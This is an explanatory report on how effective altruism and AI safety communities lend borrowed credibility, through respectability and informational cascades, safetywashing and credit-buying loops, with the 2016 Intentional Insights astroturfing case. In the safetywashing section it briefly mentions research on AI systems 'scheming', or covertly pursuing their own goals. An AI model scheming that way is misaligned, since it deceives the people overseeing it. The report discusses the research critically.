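# Respectability cascades and safetywashing: how effective altruism and AI safety communities lend credibility to people who misuse it

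## The communities and the two terms

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. It began around 2009 to 2011. The rationalist and AI safety communities share many of its people and much of its money, and all three groups have a reputation for good intentions. A person or organisation that associates with them can gain some trust from that reputation without having earned it. This "borrowed credibility" comes from whoever endorses, funds or hosts someone, and has little to do with that person's own record. The terms "respectability cascade" and "safetywashing" describe two ways of gaining it.

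### Three overlapping communities

EA's early members mostly worried about global poverty. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on how AI safety research is organised, describes a small community that cared about malaria nets, deworming programmes and kidney donation. The movement now directs tens of billions of dollars in grants and ranks existential risk from AI (the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) among its top concerns.

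The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum for essays on clear thinking that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Yudkowsky had already founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the community was early to worry about dangerous AI. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, still use LessWrong to talk to each other, and some publish their findings there first.

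The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and organisations that work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It is defined more by this work than by a shared outlook, and many of its members would not call themselves effective altruists or rationalists. Some work at universities and others at the companies that build the most capable systems.

Funding ties the groups together. American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on donors who worry about AI, and those donors often have strong ties to EA. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.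 Effective altruists make up a small part of the global health and animal welfare fields, but they dominate AI safety, partly because they took up the problem early.

Friendship and employment also tie the field together. It is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and according to Transformer it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. People also move between companies, non-profits and government. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when the article appeared. People in the field told Transformer that they and their colleagues generally handle such ties in good faith. This is their own account, and even if they are right, the ties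 create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### Belonging without membership

None of the three communities has a formal admission process or a membership register. People join by turning up, posting, taking a job or adopting the label, and nobody can speak for any of the communities as a whole. The nearest thing EA has to a headquarters is the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose mission is to grow and nurture the community. But *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023) explains that EA is loose-knit, without an obvious hierarchy, and that the Centre has authority over only some of what happens under the movement's name. Organisers have banned people from the major professional events after complaints, but more thorough action is difficult.

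These communities do have checks further in. *AI safety undervalues founders*, which favours bringing many more people into the field, cites these checks in response to the worry about falling standards. Funders can set a high bar for research grants, selective training programmes such as ARENA and MATS can reject applicants, and forum moderators can tighten their rules or change how much users' votes affect what readers see. The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, may be the strictest example. Writers can join only after existing members come to place "significant trust" in them, and a professional job in alignment is not enough.

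Each of these gatekeepers checks for a particular purpose. A grantmaker mostly wants to know whether a project is worth the money, and a moderator whether a post is worth reading. Either may learn something about a person's honesty, but they are seldom trying to assess it. Outsiders cannot easily see this, so someone who speaks at a conference or holds a well-known grant looks as if the community has approved of them, when a single committee has approved a talk or a project. A newcomer at a local meetup is in an even worse position, with no way to tell whether the regulars trust someone, quietly avoid them or have never met them.

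Informal membership also limits what anyone can do afterwards. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, had to respond to the apparent fraud of a man widely associated with the movement. He wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that if those involved had deceived others and committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles" of the EA community. He could disown them in his own name, but he had no formal membership to revoke.

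### What the good name is worth

The most obvious reward is money. A few like-minded donors fund most of the work in the field, so an organisation's existence can depend on its good standing with one of them, and the others are likely to hear about that standing.

A reputation for taking safety seriously also helps an employer recruit. Applications to MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Many of these applicants want their work to do good and could earn more elsewhere, so an employer they believe is serious about safety has an advantage that salary alone does not buy. The same reputation also leads to introductions. Where researchers, donors and company staff live and work in a handful of buildings, and some former colleagues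 have gone into government, a recommendation from the right friend can get a stranger a meeting with a donor or an official within days.

The benefit of the doubt is harder to measure, and it matters most for what follows. It is a written rule on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum* tells users that they should in general "assume good faith". The rule suits a debating site, where the usual failure is that people read malice into clumsy sentences, but it is a poor guide to deciding whom to fund or work for, and habits formed in one setting can carry over to the other. Familiarity has a similar effect. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a random applicant from the internet, whereas "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier".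 Knowing someone well does save time and is a kind of evidence, but it becomes risky to skip the vetting when people extend the same trust to someone merely because their acquaintances seem to like that person.

None of this holds for every audience. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics regarded alignment researchers as "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the reaction to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Some of that distrust survives, and it may make endorsements inside the community more valuable. Safety researchers often bypass peer review because they find it too slow, and Transformer argues that this meant giving up the legitimacy that scientists get from academic institutions. With fewer journals and credentials to go by, people have more reason to ask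 who vouches for a researcher.

The effective altruism name has also lent credibility outside the community. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) reproduces a passage in which MacAskill concedes that FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, enjoyed a lot of goodwill, and that some of it came from association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed", he wrote. The statement is conditional and does not establish that any customer deposited money because of EA, but it is more credible because MacAskill had strong reason to play the connection down.

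### From taboo views to trusted organisations

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who has many rationalist readers, introduced the phrase "respectability cascade" in a 2019 post and later summarized the idea in *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*. A cascade begins with something taboo, such as being openly gay, which is his example. When a somewhat more respectable person signs on to it, it becomes a little less taboo, which makes it easier for an even more respectable person to do the same.

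Alexander gives the steps in more detail in *The Rise And Fall Of Online Culture Wars* (2021). At first, a fair number of people hold a position that no respectable person can voice, and the only ones who say it openly are those who do not mind losing their place in normal society. Everyone attacks them, but afterwards they are "still basically standing". People with slightly more to lose see this and say the same thing. The group of open supporters grows and its average status rises, until anyone can take the position with only a minor stigma.

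Alexander's example is the opposition to online social justice activism. Around 2010, the men's rights bloggers who attacked feminism were pariahs. The provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos was offensive but slightly more respectable than they were, and the psychologist Jordan Peterson was much more respectable than Yiannopoulos. In 2016, as Alexander remembers it, journalists wavered between destroying Peterson's reputation and treating him as an interesting phenomenon, and they settled on the second. A New York Times article about the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of commentators with similar complaints, then made it common knowledge that one could hold such views and remain semi-respectable. Alexander watched these events closely, but he offers no evidence about who emboldened whom, so the case is more an illustration of the idea than a test of it.

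In Alexander's account, a respectability cascade makes a view acceptable, and Yiannopoulos and Peterson are steps in that process. The account is neutral about whether the view deserves acceptance. Alexander describes atheism, gay rights and the campaign against social justice activists in the same way, and few readers will approve of all three.

He also describes the reverse process, which he calls a "disrespectability cascade". If enough supporters of gay rights boycott a restaurant chain, eating there starts to signal indifference to gay rights, so more of them stay away and the signal becomes stronger. If only a few take part, eating there signals nothing. The outcome depends on what people expect others to do, and may have little to do with the merits of the original complaint. The same could be true when a charge of bad faith begins to spread about an organisation.

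This report uses "respectability cascade" more broadly than Alexander does. He applies the term to things that were once taboo. Here it also covers people and organisations that gain respectability, and the starting point is more often obscurity than taboo. For example, a little-known group might get a small grant, which makes it easier for a respected researcher to join its board, and the researcher's name then reassures a larger donor.

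Errors arise differently when a respectability cascade promotes a person or organisation instead of an idea. Anyone can examine an argument for atheism, however disreputable the first people to make it were. Most supporters cannot check whether a founder keeps customers' money in separate accounts or will honour a promise when it becomes expensive, so they rely on earlier supporters. The term is still neutral, as it was in Alexander's usage, because honest organisations gain standing in the same way. Every new charity needs a first backer and uses that backer's name to find a second. A cascade is therefore no sign of wrongdoing, but it becomes a problem when later supporters treat earlier support as proof that somebody has checked.

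### Safetywashing and the question of intent

Safetywashing means presenting a company, product or piece of research, intentionally or not, as better for AI safety than it is. The term is modeled on "greenwashing". The practice is a form of borrowed credibility because it relies on the trust that the AI safety community has built.

Transformer applies "safetywashing" to the way the leaders of AI companies talk. On its account, they warn that powerful models could be catastrophic, then reassure the public that they are the responsible ones and must build such models quickly, before someone worse does. This is nearly the opposite of what tobacco companies did when they hid the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. The people who make the AI companies' argument may well believe it, and it might be right. The charge of safetywashing holds only if a company is made to look safer than it is, so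 settling it requires evidence about the company's conduct, not just its leaders' statements.

"Whether or not on purpose" leaves room for three quite different kinds of actor.

A deliberate deceiver makes a claim they know is false, or a promise they know they will break, because they benefit from it. Bankman-Fried is the clearest example, since a New York jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

A self-deceiver believes the flattering story partly because it is flattering or useful. This can happen to careful and sincere people. In a paper quoted by Transformer, one group of researchers warned of it within AI safety. They compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems (covert pursuit of the system's own goals) with research from fifty years ago on teaching language to apes, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. The group wrote that most AI safety researchers are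 motivated by genuine concern, and that this concern may lead them to over-interpret results that seem to confirm the danger.

Bad incentives can distort what well-meaning people tell the public, even if they believe nothing false and tell no lies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers, policy staff and communications staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers who expected a refusal asked themselves why they should start such a project at all. The article includes no reply from OpenAI. If the account is accurate, the public would get too positive a picture even if every published paper were honest, because researchers never wrote the unflattering ones.

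A deliberate deceiver, a self-deceiver and a well-meaning person under pressure can look alike for years, because outsiders lack most of the evidence that would distinguish them. Private messages that contradict public statements point to a deliberate deceiver. A self-deceiver's private messages should match their public statements, but their mistakes should all favour the same conclusion. A well-meaning person under pressure should behave better once the pressure lifts, but competition between AI companies rarely eases enough to test this. A Daily Nous writer made a related point about FTX. The writer first thought that the charge of using EA as moral cover was easy to make and hard to substantiate, because it depends so much on mind-reading, and reconsidered only when Bankman-Fried appeared to admit in an interview that EA was "mostly a front".

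Few people admit to acting in bad faith, so this report defines a "low-integrity actor" by conduct, as someone who deceives others or breaks commitments when it benefits them. Applying the term requires evidence of the deception or the broken commitment. A disappointing result or a critic's guess about motive is not enough. Judging endorsers requires the same care, because someone relying on an endorsement can't tell whether the endorser was in on a deception, preferred not to look too closely, or made an honest mistake on the evidence available.

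## How borrowed credibility grows

Honest, careful people can all end up endorsing someone who does not deserve it. Economists have modeled how this happens when people act in turn and learn from each other's choices. A more recent argument, from LessWrong, is about people who exploit this process by using the trust they already have to gain more.

### Endorsers who learn from each other

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who face the same decision one after another. Each person has some evidence of their own and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence they had. An informational cascade starts once it makes sense for the next person to copy the previous one, whatever their own evidence suggests. From then on, people's choices reveal nothing about their own evidence.

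Suppose a series of funders decide in turn whether to endorse a new organisation. Half of new organisations are good and half are bad. Each funder investigates and reaches a private judgement that is right 70% of the time, then endorses the organisation if it seems more likely to be good than bad, given everything they know. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they toss a coin.

If the organisation is bad, the first funder, who has only her own judgement to go on, wrongly endorses it 30% of the time. The second funder sees her endorsement. If his own judgement is also favourable, he endorses too. If it is unfavourable, the two judgements cancel out and he tosses a coin. Both therefore endorse the bad organisation in 19.5% of cases. In 9% both misjudge it, and in 10.5% only she does but the coin toss leads him to endorse.

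The third funder sees two endorsements. Even if her own investigation went badly for the organisation, she should put the chance that it is good at about 57%, because the first endorsement cancels out her own finding and the second is still some evidence, even though it may have come from a coin toss. She therefore endorses the organisation whatever she finds. The fourth funder knows this, so he learns nothing from her endorsement. He is in the same position she was and endorses too, as does everyone after him.

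Two early rejections, which happen in 59.5% of cases, lead every later funder to reject the organisation too. In the remaining 21%, the first two funders disagree, their judgements cancel out, and the third funder starts afresh. A cascade eventually starts, and it goes the wrong way in 19.5 out of 79 cases, so every later funder endorses the bad organisation about 25% of the time.

If eleven funders pooled their independent judgements and followed the majority, they would endorse a bad organisation only about 8% of the time, compared with 30% for one funder acting alone. When funders decide in turn instead, many funders are hardly more reliable than the first one alone, though the organisation can end up with a long list of supporters.

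The first two endorsements on that list put the odds at about three to one that the organisation is good, and the next eight don't change them. An outsider who mistook all ten for separate checks would put the odds at almost 5,000 to one, even though nobody had lied to them and no funder had been lazy.

A cascade can break easily because it rests on so little evidence, and Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why mass behaviour is fragile. If someone in the example published a single unfavourable judgement, no more reliable than anyone else's, the next funder with private doubts would refuse, however many others had already endorsed. If nobody publishes anything, the error can last indefinitely. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note that cascades can block learning completely.

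In Scott Alexander's respectability cascade, each new supporter makes it safer for others to give their support. An informational cascade instead spreads by changing what people believe about the thing they are supporting. Both may well influence a real funder, but publishing the early supporters' evidence would stop only the informational cascade.

Real funders can also ask each other why they said yes. This helps more if the answer is evidence than if it is that somebody else had already said yes. In a small field, they may also have heard the same things from the same friends. Their judgements would then not be independent, and even a majority vote would be less reliable than you would expect from the 8% figure.

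The example also assumes that nobody tries to manipulate the endorsements. If a bad organisation can arrange its first endorsement, perhaps from a friend of the founder, and everyone takes it for an honest judgement, the second funder endorses 65% of the time. The organisation then wins over every later funder in about 74% of cases, instead of 25%.

### Buying trust with trust

*Don’t let people buy credit with borrowed funds*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, is about people who buy such favours repeatedly, with resources that belong to others. By "creditworthiness" its author means how willing people are to put a resource in someone's care, expecting to get it back or to make a return. The resource is usually money, though the author thinks that social standing can work in a similar way. On this account, most large frauds follow the same steps:

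1. Someone gains control of other people's resources, by borrowing them or by looking after them.
2. They spend some of those resources on looking more creditworthy.
3. People then trust them with more.
4. They spend part of that in the same way, and the cycle repeats.
5. A shock makes people look again, and the whole thing collapses.

The post's main example is FTX. Another example is Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, went to prison for fraud. According to the post, Holmes used investors' money to recruit people with strong reputations, whose endorsements attracted more investors.

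The danger depends on how much new trust someone can gain with each unit of borrowed trust. Suppose they start with one borrowed unit, use up everything they hold in each round, gain 1.5 new units for every unit used, and never give any back.

| Rounds completed | Units held | Units owed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 74.9 |

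After eight rounds this person controls about 26 times what they started with and looks very successful to outsiders. They also owe about 75 units, of which they could return only a third. If each unit spent brought in only 0.9 of a new one, they would be down to 0.43 units after eight rounds, and the scheme would die out before many people had heard of it. The scheme grows only if this figure is above one, so a community that becomes slightly quicker to trust can turn a failing scheme into a growing one.

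No real scheme would keep a constant multiplier. The author expects further trust to become harder to gain as fewer credulous people remain and suspicion grows, while keeping up appearances matters more and more. Organisations in this position often increase their spending on public relations sharply, which the author treats as a warning sign. Two other signs are a young organisation hiring a PR agency before it has done anything else visible, and an organisation having a lot of awards for being "the most trustworthy". These are rules of thumb, and the post doesn't count how many honest organisations they would wrongly flag. They would also miss some frauds. A reader pointed out that Theranos lasted ten years and Enron, the energy company, fifteen, so neither would have stood out for its speed.

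Most organisations spend money to attract money, and most of them are honest. The author distinguishes them from the schemes by what the spending leaves behind. A company that borrows money to build a factory can earn returns from it and use it as security for the next loan. Ordinary marketing also has a real effect, because it tells buyers what a product does and lets them decide whether it is worth the price. The schemes buy only the appearance of creditworthiness, which leaves nothing to help repay anyone. On this view, an exchange that advertises its safety is doing normal business if it pays for the advertisements out of its fees, but not if it uses its customers' deposits.

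This test is harder to apply to a charity. The author calls charity "a breeding ground" for such schemes, because a charity can spend donations on raising more donations without finding out whether it has helped anyone. But public goods are often underfunded because it is hard to get everyone to contribute, and a charity that spends a dollar to raise several may be solving that problem. The author concedes that good projects of this kind often look like credit-buying schemes early on. Much of EA and AI safety consists of such projects, and some will not show results for many years, if at all, so rapid early growth in support is poor evidence against any of them.

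Someone who depends on bought trust has an unusually strong reason to control what others say. They control their growing resources only as long as people believe something false about the returns, so one credible critic could end that control. An honest organisation also dislikes criticism, but it can point to its assets or results. The author adds that threats of punishment deter least when the potential damage is greatest. A founder who already faces decades in prison adds little to their penalty by deceiving more victims, and waiting for a lucky turn in the market may be their best remaining option.

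People can also trade endorsements. The author's example is a powerful potential ally who offers to praise you if you praise them. This harms anyone who relies on either person's word, since each now has a reason to keep quiet if their opinion changes. A reader replied that a therapist and a mechanic who send each other customers may be helping those customers, provided each really thinks the other is good. The author largely agreed, but still found such deals "a bit dicey". In a field where the same few dozen people review, fund and employ each other, such deals may form without an explicit offer.

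### A track record made of trust

Eight years earlier, Ben Hoffman had made a related argument about effective altruism in his essay *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017). Hoffman had worked at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. The essay begins with a three-year-old who was supposed to earn stickers for good behaviour but covered the whole chart with them herself. He worried that EA organisations were similarly treating the trust people had placed in them as proof that they had earned it.

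GiveWell predicted how much good a charity would do, using randomised trials and checks that the charity was running its programme. But when it measured its own impact, Hoffman wrote, it counted visits to its website and the money donors gave on its advice. Both figures measure how much people trust GiveWell. His main example was VillageReach, which helped deliver vaccines in Mozambique. GiveWell estimated that it saved lives for $1,000 each. It was GiveWell's top-rated charity from 2009 until late 2011, and it received over $2 million as a result. GiveWell later doubted that the pilot programme had worked as well as it first thought, yet according to Hoffman its impact page still counted the money as a success.

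In Hoffman's view, GiveWell then used this credibility to enter more speculative fields through Open Philanthropy, where outsiders could verify less. The Centre for Effective Altruism later promoted EA Funds, which let donors leave their giving decisions to expert managers, all of whom worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Each step relied on trust gained in the one before, and Hoffman wanted to know whether this debt of trust had been "paid off or merely rolled over".

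GiveWell told Hoffman that it had not prioritised a follow-up study of VillageReach because it had already found problems with the programme's expansion and reasons to doubt its own first conclusion. It had stopped commissioning outside reviews in 2013, citing their cost and the scrutiny it was already getting, and said it would welcome volunteers. The Centre for Effective Altruism said that it had picked the fund managers from the organisations whose evaluations it respected most, and that these managers knew best which gaps Open Philanthropy would leave.

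Readers of the EA Forum version of *Effective altruism is self-recommending* raised other objections. One argued that GiveWell had earned its credibility because it published its reasoning for anyone to judge. Hoffman replied that making it easy for outsiders to check your work is different from having checked it. Another reader disputed his complaint that GiveWell had not closely analysed malaria rates where one of its top charities handed out bed nets. This reader said that randomised trials had already shown that nets work, and that local malaria rates change for too many other reasons to overturn that evidence. Hoffman still thought such a large effect ought to show up in the data.

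The reader has the stronger argument in that exchange about bed nets. GiveWell had trials behind its early recommendations, so much of its credibility there was earned, and Hoffman himself thought it was doing unusually well for a major funder. His argument is strongest for grants to influence the development of AI, which have nothing like a trial behind them. A donor who trusts an AI grant because the bed nets worked is applying trust earned in a field with evidence to one with very little.

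None of this is an accusation of fraud. Hoffman wrote that not all "confidence games" are bad and gave US Social Security as an example that many people are glad to have. In EA Forum comments, he called the phrase "compared to a Ponzi scheme" a "pretty unfortunate compression" of his argument.

### Does trust behave like money?

Hoffman was also one of the sharpest critics of *Don't let people buy credit with borrowed funds*, although he agreed that the loops it describes exist and do harm. He complained that he could not tell whom the post was advising or what they should do. His own essay had advised people who already found EA credible to check whether an organisation had finished its first job properly before counting that job as a reason to give it a second. The author answered that the post was for anyone who cares how well groups and societies function, and admitted being unhappy with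 the title.

A deeper disagreement was about whether prestige can be invested. Hoffman argued that nobody hands over prestige the way a depositor hands over money and expects it back, so prestige has no owner who invests it and no return that anyone could calculate. He thought that academia behaves more like a central bank, which manages how much credit circulates, than like an investor. The author replied that endorsing someone resembles an investment. If you endorse a lot of people, each endorsement is worth less, and if the people you endorse become widely respected, you gain too. But the author admitted "really crucial disanalogies" and said there is no clean way to sell. An investor can sell shares in an afternoon, but someone who has praised a founder for years can only fall silent or publicly change their mind.

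Hoffman's criticism is a reason not to take the numbers in the table above too literally. The table works for money because someone can add up what the borrower holds and owes. Nobody can do that for reputation, and an endorser who passes on trust may have no less of it afterwards. The basic idea still holds if reputation gained in one round makes it easier to gain more in the next, and the careers of both honest and dishonest people suggest that it often does.

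He also objected that the author treated the hard part as easy. From outside, money a founder wastes on impressing the next donor can look just like money well spent, and he called telling them apart "the whole problem". Hoffman suggested checking whether someone has paid off the supposedly independent people you rely on. The author found this useful but too narrow, because it ignores how much new trust each payment brings in.

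Another reader went further and argued that the loop has little to do with fraud. Many worthwhile projects succeed only if enough people join, so each supporter has to attract others before there is anything to show. On this view, Theranos built up support much as an ordinary start-up does, but Holmes lied far more than founders usually do. The author called this "not a crazy view". Someone else doubted that the post's examples fit its pattern. This reader thought Enron's main problem was a single shift into long-term contracts valued using unrealistic forecasts, and that FTX had likewise changed its business once without compounding anything.

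These objections leave the post more useful for explaining how a small deception becomes a large one than for deciding who is deceiving anybody.

### The route through newcomers

A person can borrow a community's credibility without a chain of endorsers or a marketing budget if their target is new enough. Members of the EA and rationalist communities have described how this happens at meetups and seminars. A newcomer who thinks highly of the community meets someone confident who seems to belong there. This person might want an app built without pay for a start-up that will supposedly improve the world, and promise to donate to an effective charity later. They might be recruiting for an organisation that the regulars avoid, or looking for someone to exploit sexually. The newcomer assumes they represent the community, although nobody has endorsed them.

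Insiders can easily overlook borrowed credibility because they already know who matters and who just turns up, and they may assume that everyone else does too. Those who do notice it may feel that it is not their job to warn strangers, and a newcomer who has a bad experience may leave without telling anyone.

These communities attract people who can make good targets because they are often willing to give money, work hard for a cause and take strange ideas seriously. A dishonest person can easily tell which sales pitch to use on them. The same is true of most groups with intense moral commitments, including religious and political ones, and some members think that EA and the rationalists do better than many of those. That is an impression, and testing it would require comparable records of complaints from each kind of group.

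Organisations can also gain from newcomers' ignorance. Some have a poor reputation among experienced members, usually because their work is weak, but hardly anyone says so in public. Grantmakers understandably stay quiet, because they are short of time and fewer people might apply if rejections came with a published list of faults. A recent graduate considering a job at such an organisation therefore sees its association with the movement but not its reputation within it. An honest organisation can suffer too, if it never learns why its applications fail and so cannot fix the problem.

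This route can also start the kinds of growth described earlier. Ten volunteers who joined because they trusted the community make an organisation look well supported. A donor may assume all ten have looked into it, when they all relied on their trust in the same community.

### Exploitation or pressure from within?

In the explanations above, the trouble starts with someone who takes advantage of a trusting group. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, proposed a rival explanation in 2023. He suggested that groups can produce extreme conduct on their own, because members feel pressure to prove their commitment.

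This process can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a group admires people who make sacrifices for its cause. An insecure member might work longer hours than everyone else, give away more money, or defend a conclusion that others find too strange. If the group approves, the next insecure member has to go a little further to stand out. People who dislike the direction leave, and those who stay have fewer moderate friends to compare themselves with. After a few years, someone may do something in good faith that would have horrified the group at the start.

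The two explanations predict different personal histories. Someone who exploits communities has probably done something similar before, in another city or cause, so former colleagues and housemates are worth asking. If the group led the person to behave this way, their earlier life should look unremarkable, and they should have become more extreme after joining, particularly as they came to depend on other members for work, housing and friends.

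Asking who gained and who was allowed to know also helps distinguish an exploiter from a member who is proving their commitment. An exploiter usually gains money, sex or power and hides the conduct from the group, which would disapprove. A member proving their commitment often loses something too and wants the rest of the group to see it, although they may all hide it from outsiders. Private messages in which members praise each other for going further are also evidence that the group encouraged the conduct.

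A group's behavior after someone leaves is harder to fake. If the conduct stops, that person was probably the main cause. If people with no particular tie to them continue it, or branches whose members never met them have the same problem, the cause is more likely to be norms the branches share.

In many cases, the individual and the community's habits may both be partly to blame. Pressure to prove commitment helps an exploiter, who can describe unpaid work as a test of dedication and a complaint as a lack of it. Blaming a single bad actor lets a community keep its habits, while a hostile critic may prefer to blame those habits. A criminal conviction does not settle the matter, because a court decides whether the defendant broke the law, not whether the people around the defendant made the crime more likely. Answering that question would require comparing how often such conduct occurs in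 groups that demand a lot of their members and in similar groups that demand little.

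## Intentional Insights: a small organisation checked by volunteers in 2016

Intentional Insights was a small non-profit in Ohio that used articles, videos and social media to promote rational thinking and effective giving to a wide audience. Gleb Tsipursky, who founded it with his wife in 2014, ran the organisation and began posting on the EA Forum in October 2015. A year later, Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues published *Concerns with Intentional Insights* (2016), an open letter alleging that he had overstated other groups' support, failed to disclose paid praise and inflated his organisation's reach. They did not accuse him of a crime, and little money was at stake. Tsipursky replied at length and almost all the evidence was public, so readers could compare each allegation with his answer.

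### What the letter alleged

The charge about endorsements is a simple case of borrowed credibility. Intentional Insights' website listed "active collaborations" with several EA groups, some of which had done little more than answer questions about web traffic. Tsipursky had also posted notes from a Skype call with Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism without Vaughan's consent, and the post implied that Vaughan had given his endorsement. Tsipursky apologised, edited the post and said he had learned from the experience. In May 2016 Michelle Hutchinson asked him to stop claiming the support of Giving What We Can, a group she ran whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The group was still on the list of collaborations in mid-October.

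Tsipursky replied that, after Hutchinson's email, he had explained that "collaboration" meant these groups had told him how many clicks and donations they could trace to his articles. The new wording was more accurate, but it still used the name of an organisation that did not want to appear as a supporter.

The charge about paid praise was more serious. Kaufman and colleagues accused Tsipursky of astroturfing, which means making support from affiliated people look spontaneous. Contractors for Intentional Insights left compliments on its blog, and the organisation replied from its own account, thanking them as if they were strangers. Contractors also praised Tsipursky's posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong without mentioning that he paid them. In March 2016 a LessWrong user noticed one of these comments. Tsipursky agreed that it was a problem and addressed it, but he left similar comments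 by other contractors alone until someone pointed those out too, even though he knew about them because he had already replied to some.

Contractors and volunteers gave his self-help book five-star reviews on Amazon, mostly without disclosing their connection. When people on Facebook criticised his design for an EA T-shirt, he said he had run it by multiple people, at least five of whom were on his payroll.

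Tsipursky denied asking supporters to upvote his posts and demanded that his critics prove the accusation or withdraw it. Six hours later, someone produced a screenshot of him asking for upvotes in a Facebook group for Intentional Insights insiders. He later conceded that he had been "less than fully forthcoming".

His main defence was that these people were enthusiasts who used their real names and posted in their unpaid time, without instructions from him. He contrasted this with GiveWell, whose staff had once praised it online under invented names. But he took on contractors only if they volunteered at least two hours for every paid hour, and someone whose paid work depends on volunteering has a financial reason to leave a kind comment while volunteering. At $3 an hour, the minimum on the freelancing site he used, this came to $1 per hour worked. Kaufman and colleagues noted that this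 could still be above the legal minimum wage where the contractors lived, which was about $0.54 in Nigeria.

Tsipursky also pointed out that contractors had volunteered before he paid them and about half of them donated to the organisation. One gave $50 a month out of a $300 salary. Kaufman and colleagues accepted this as evidence of real support, but it does not excuse the missing disclosures. Even if the praise is sincere, a reader who sees five compliments wants to know whether the writers work for the person they praise.

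The claims about reach were the easiest to check.

| What Tsipursky claimed | What Kaufman and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| His posts for The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving, regularly reached over 5,000 people, at least 12% of whom donated | About 3,000 visitors to all his posts there combined, and probably two or three donations |
| Readers had shared his articles thousands of times | He had counted Facebook likes and views on StumbleUpon, a site for discovering web pages, as shares |
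| An article of his appeared on TIME's website, which had 65 million views | 132 clicks from the article to the charities and evaluators it recommended, 70 of which did not leave immediately |
| 10,000 people followed him on Twitter out of genuine interest | The account followed about as many people as followed it, and many of them promised to follow back anyone who followed them |
| He was a "best-selling author" | His book briefly led a very small Amazon category, and sold about 500 copies at $3 |

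The 12% figure came from a reference letter by a former employee of The Life You Can Save, so Tsipursky may have believed it. But the figure implied around 600 donations per article, and elsewhere he cited an article in a major news outlet as a success because it had led to two donations. He defended the label "best-selling author" as standard practice among authors who top any list. Kaufman and colleagues agreed that the practice may be common but still thought it misleading.

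He did accept one criticism, that many of the likes on his Facebook posts came from "clickfarms", accounts run to sell likes, which his paid advertising had attracted by accident. He said he had stopped advertising in the countries where they operate. But according to one commenter, he told a board meeting in September that his Twitter and Pinterest followings were good news, although critics had explained in August why most of those followers were probably not genuine either.

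### Was he sincere?

Several people who had looked at the evidence thought Tsipursky meant well. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the letter, believed he was genuinely interested in doing good. Another commenter, who had spent a lot of time giving him feedback, argued that he could not be a con artist, because con artists want quick money for little effort. Tsipursky had put large amounts of his own money and time into the organisation and had its name tattooed on his forearm. The commenter wanted people to demand specific changes before they gave up on him.

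There was also some evidence that he was useful. An employee of The Life You Can Save said he had made helpful introductions, and one of his articles led to $500 in donations to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Kaufman and colleagues called it impressive that he had got articles into TIME and the Huffington Post, and thought the total donations were certainly higher than the amount they could trace. A Facebook critic of the organisation called his later post on marketing EA "highly competent".

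Gregory Lewis, another co-author, judged the work much more harshly but took a similar view of the motive. He guessed that most of the behaviour came from incompetence and self-serving bias, although he thought malice better explained some of Tsipursky's replies. Lewis thought the distinction hardly mattered, because people had approached Tsipursky repeatedly and he had kept doing the same things. A commenter made the practical point that a community can see only behaviour, so it has to respond to that.

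Going by the letter, Tsipursky could have been deceiving himself for much of this period. He seems to have readily believed good news about his own work, and the errors in his figures favoured him. Self-deception is a harder explanation to accept for the denial about upvotes and the comments he left undisclosed after agreeing that such comments were misleading. Those are better evidence of low integrity than any of the inflated numbers.

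### Two months of spare time

In *Details Behind the InIn Document* (2016), Kaufman described how the letter came about. Intentional Insights was raising money at EA Global, the movement's main conference, and discussions there prompted him to write a Facebook post in August about a conversation with Tsipursky. The post drew more than 500 comments, many describing other incidents. He thought busy people would never read the thread, so he began collecting the evidence in a document.

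The document was nearly complete by the end of August but took almost two more months to finish. Everyone was working in their spare time, Kaufman lost interest, and Shulman and Lewis did most of the remaining work. They sent Tsipursky a draft on 16 September and changed it where they thought his objections were fair. He saw it again in October, and they updated it once more before publishing it on the 24th. By then it had gone through about 2,000 edits.

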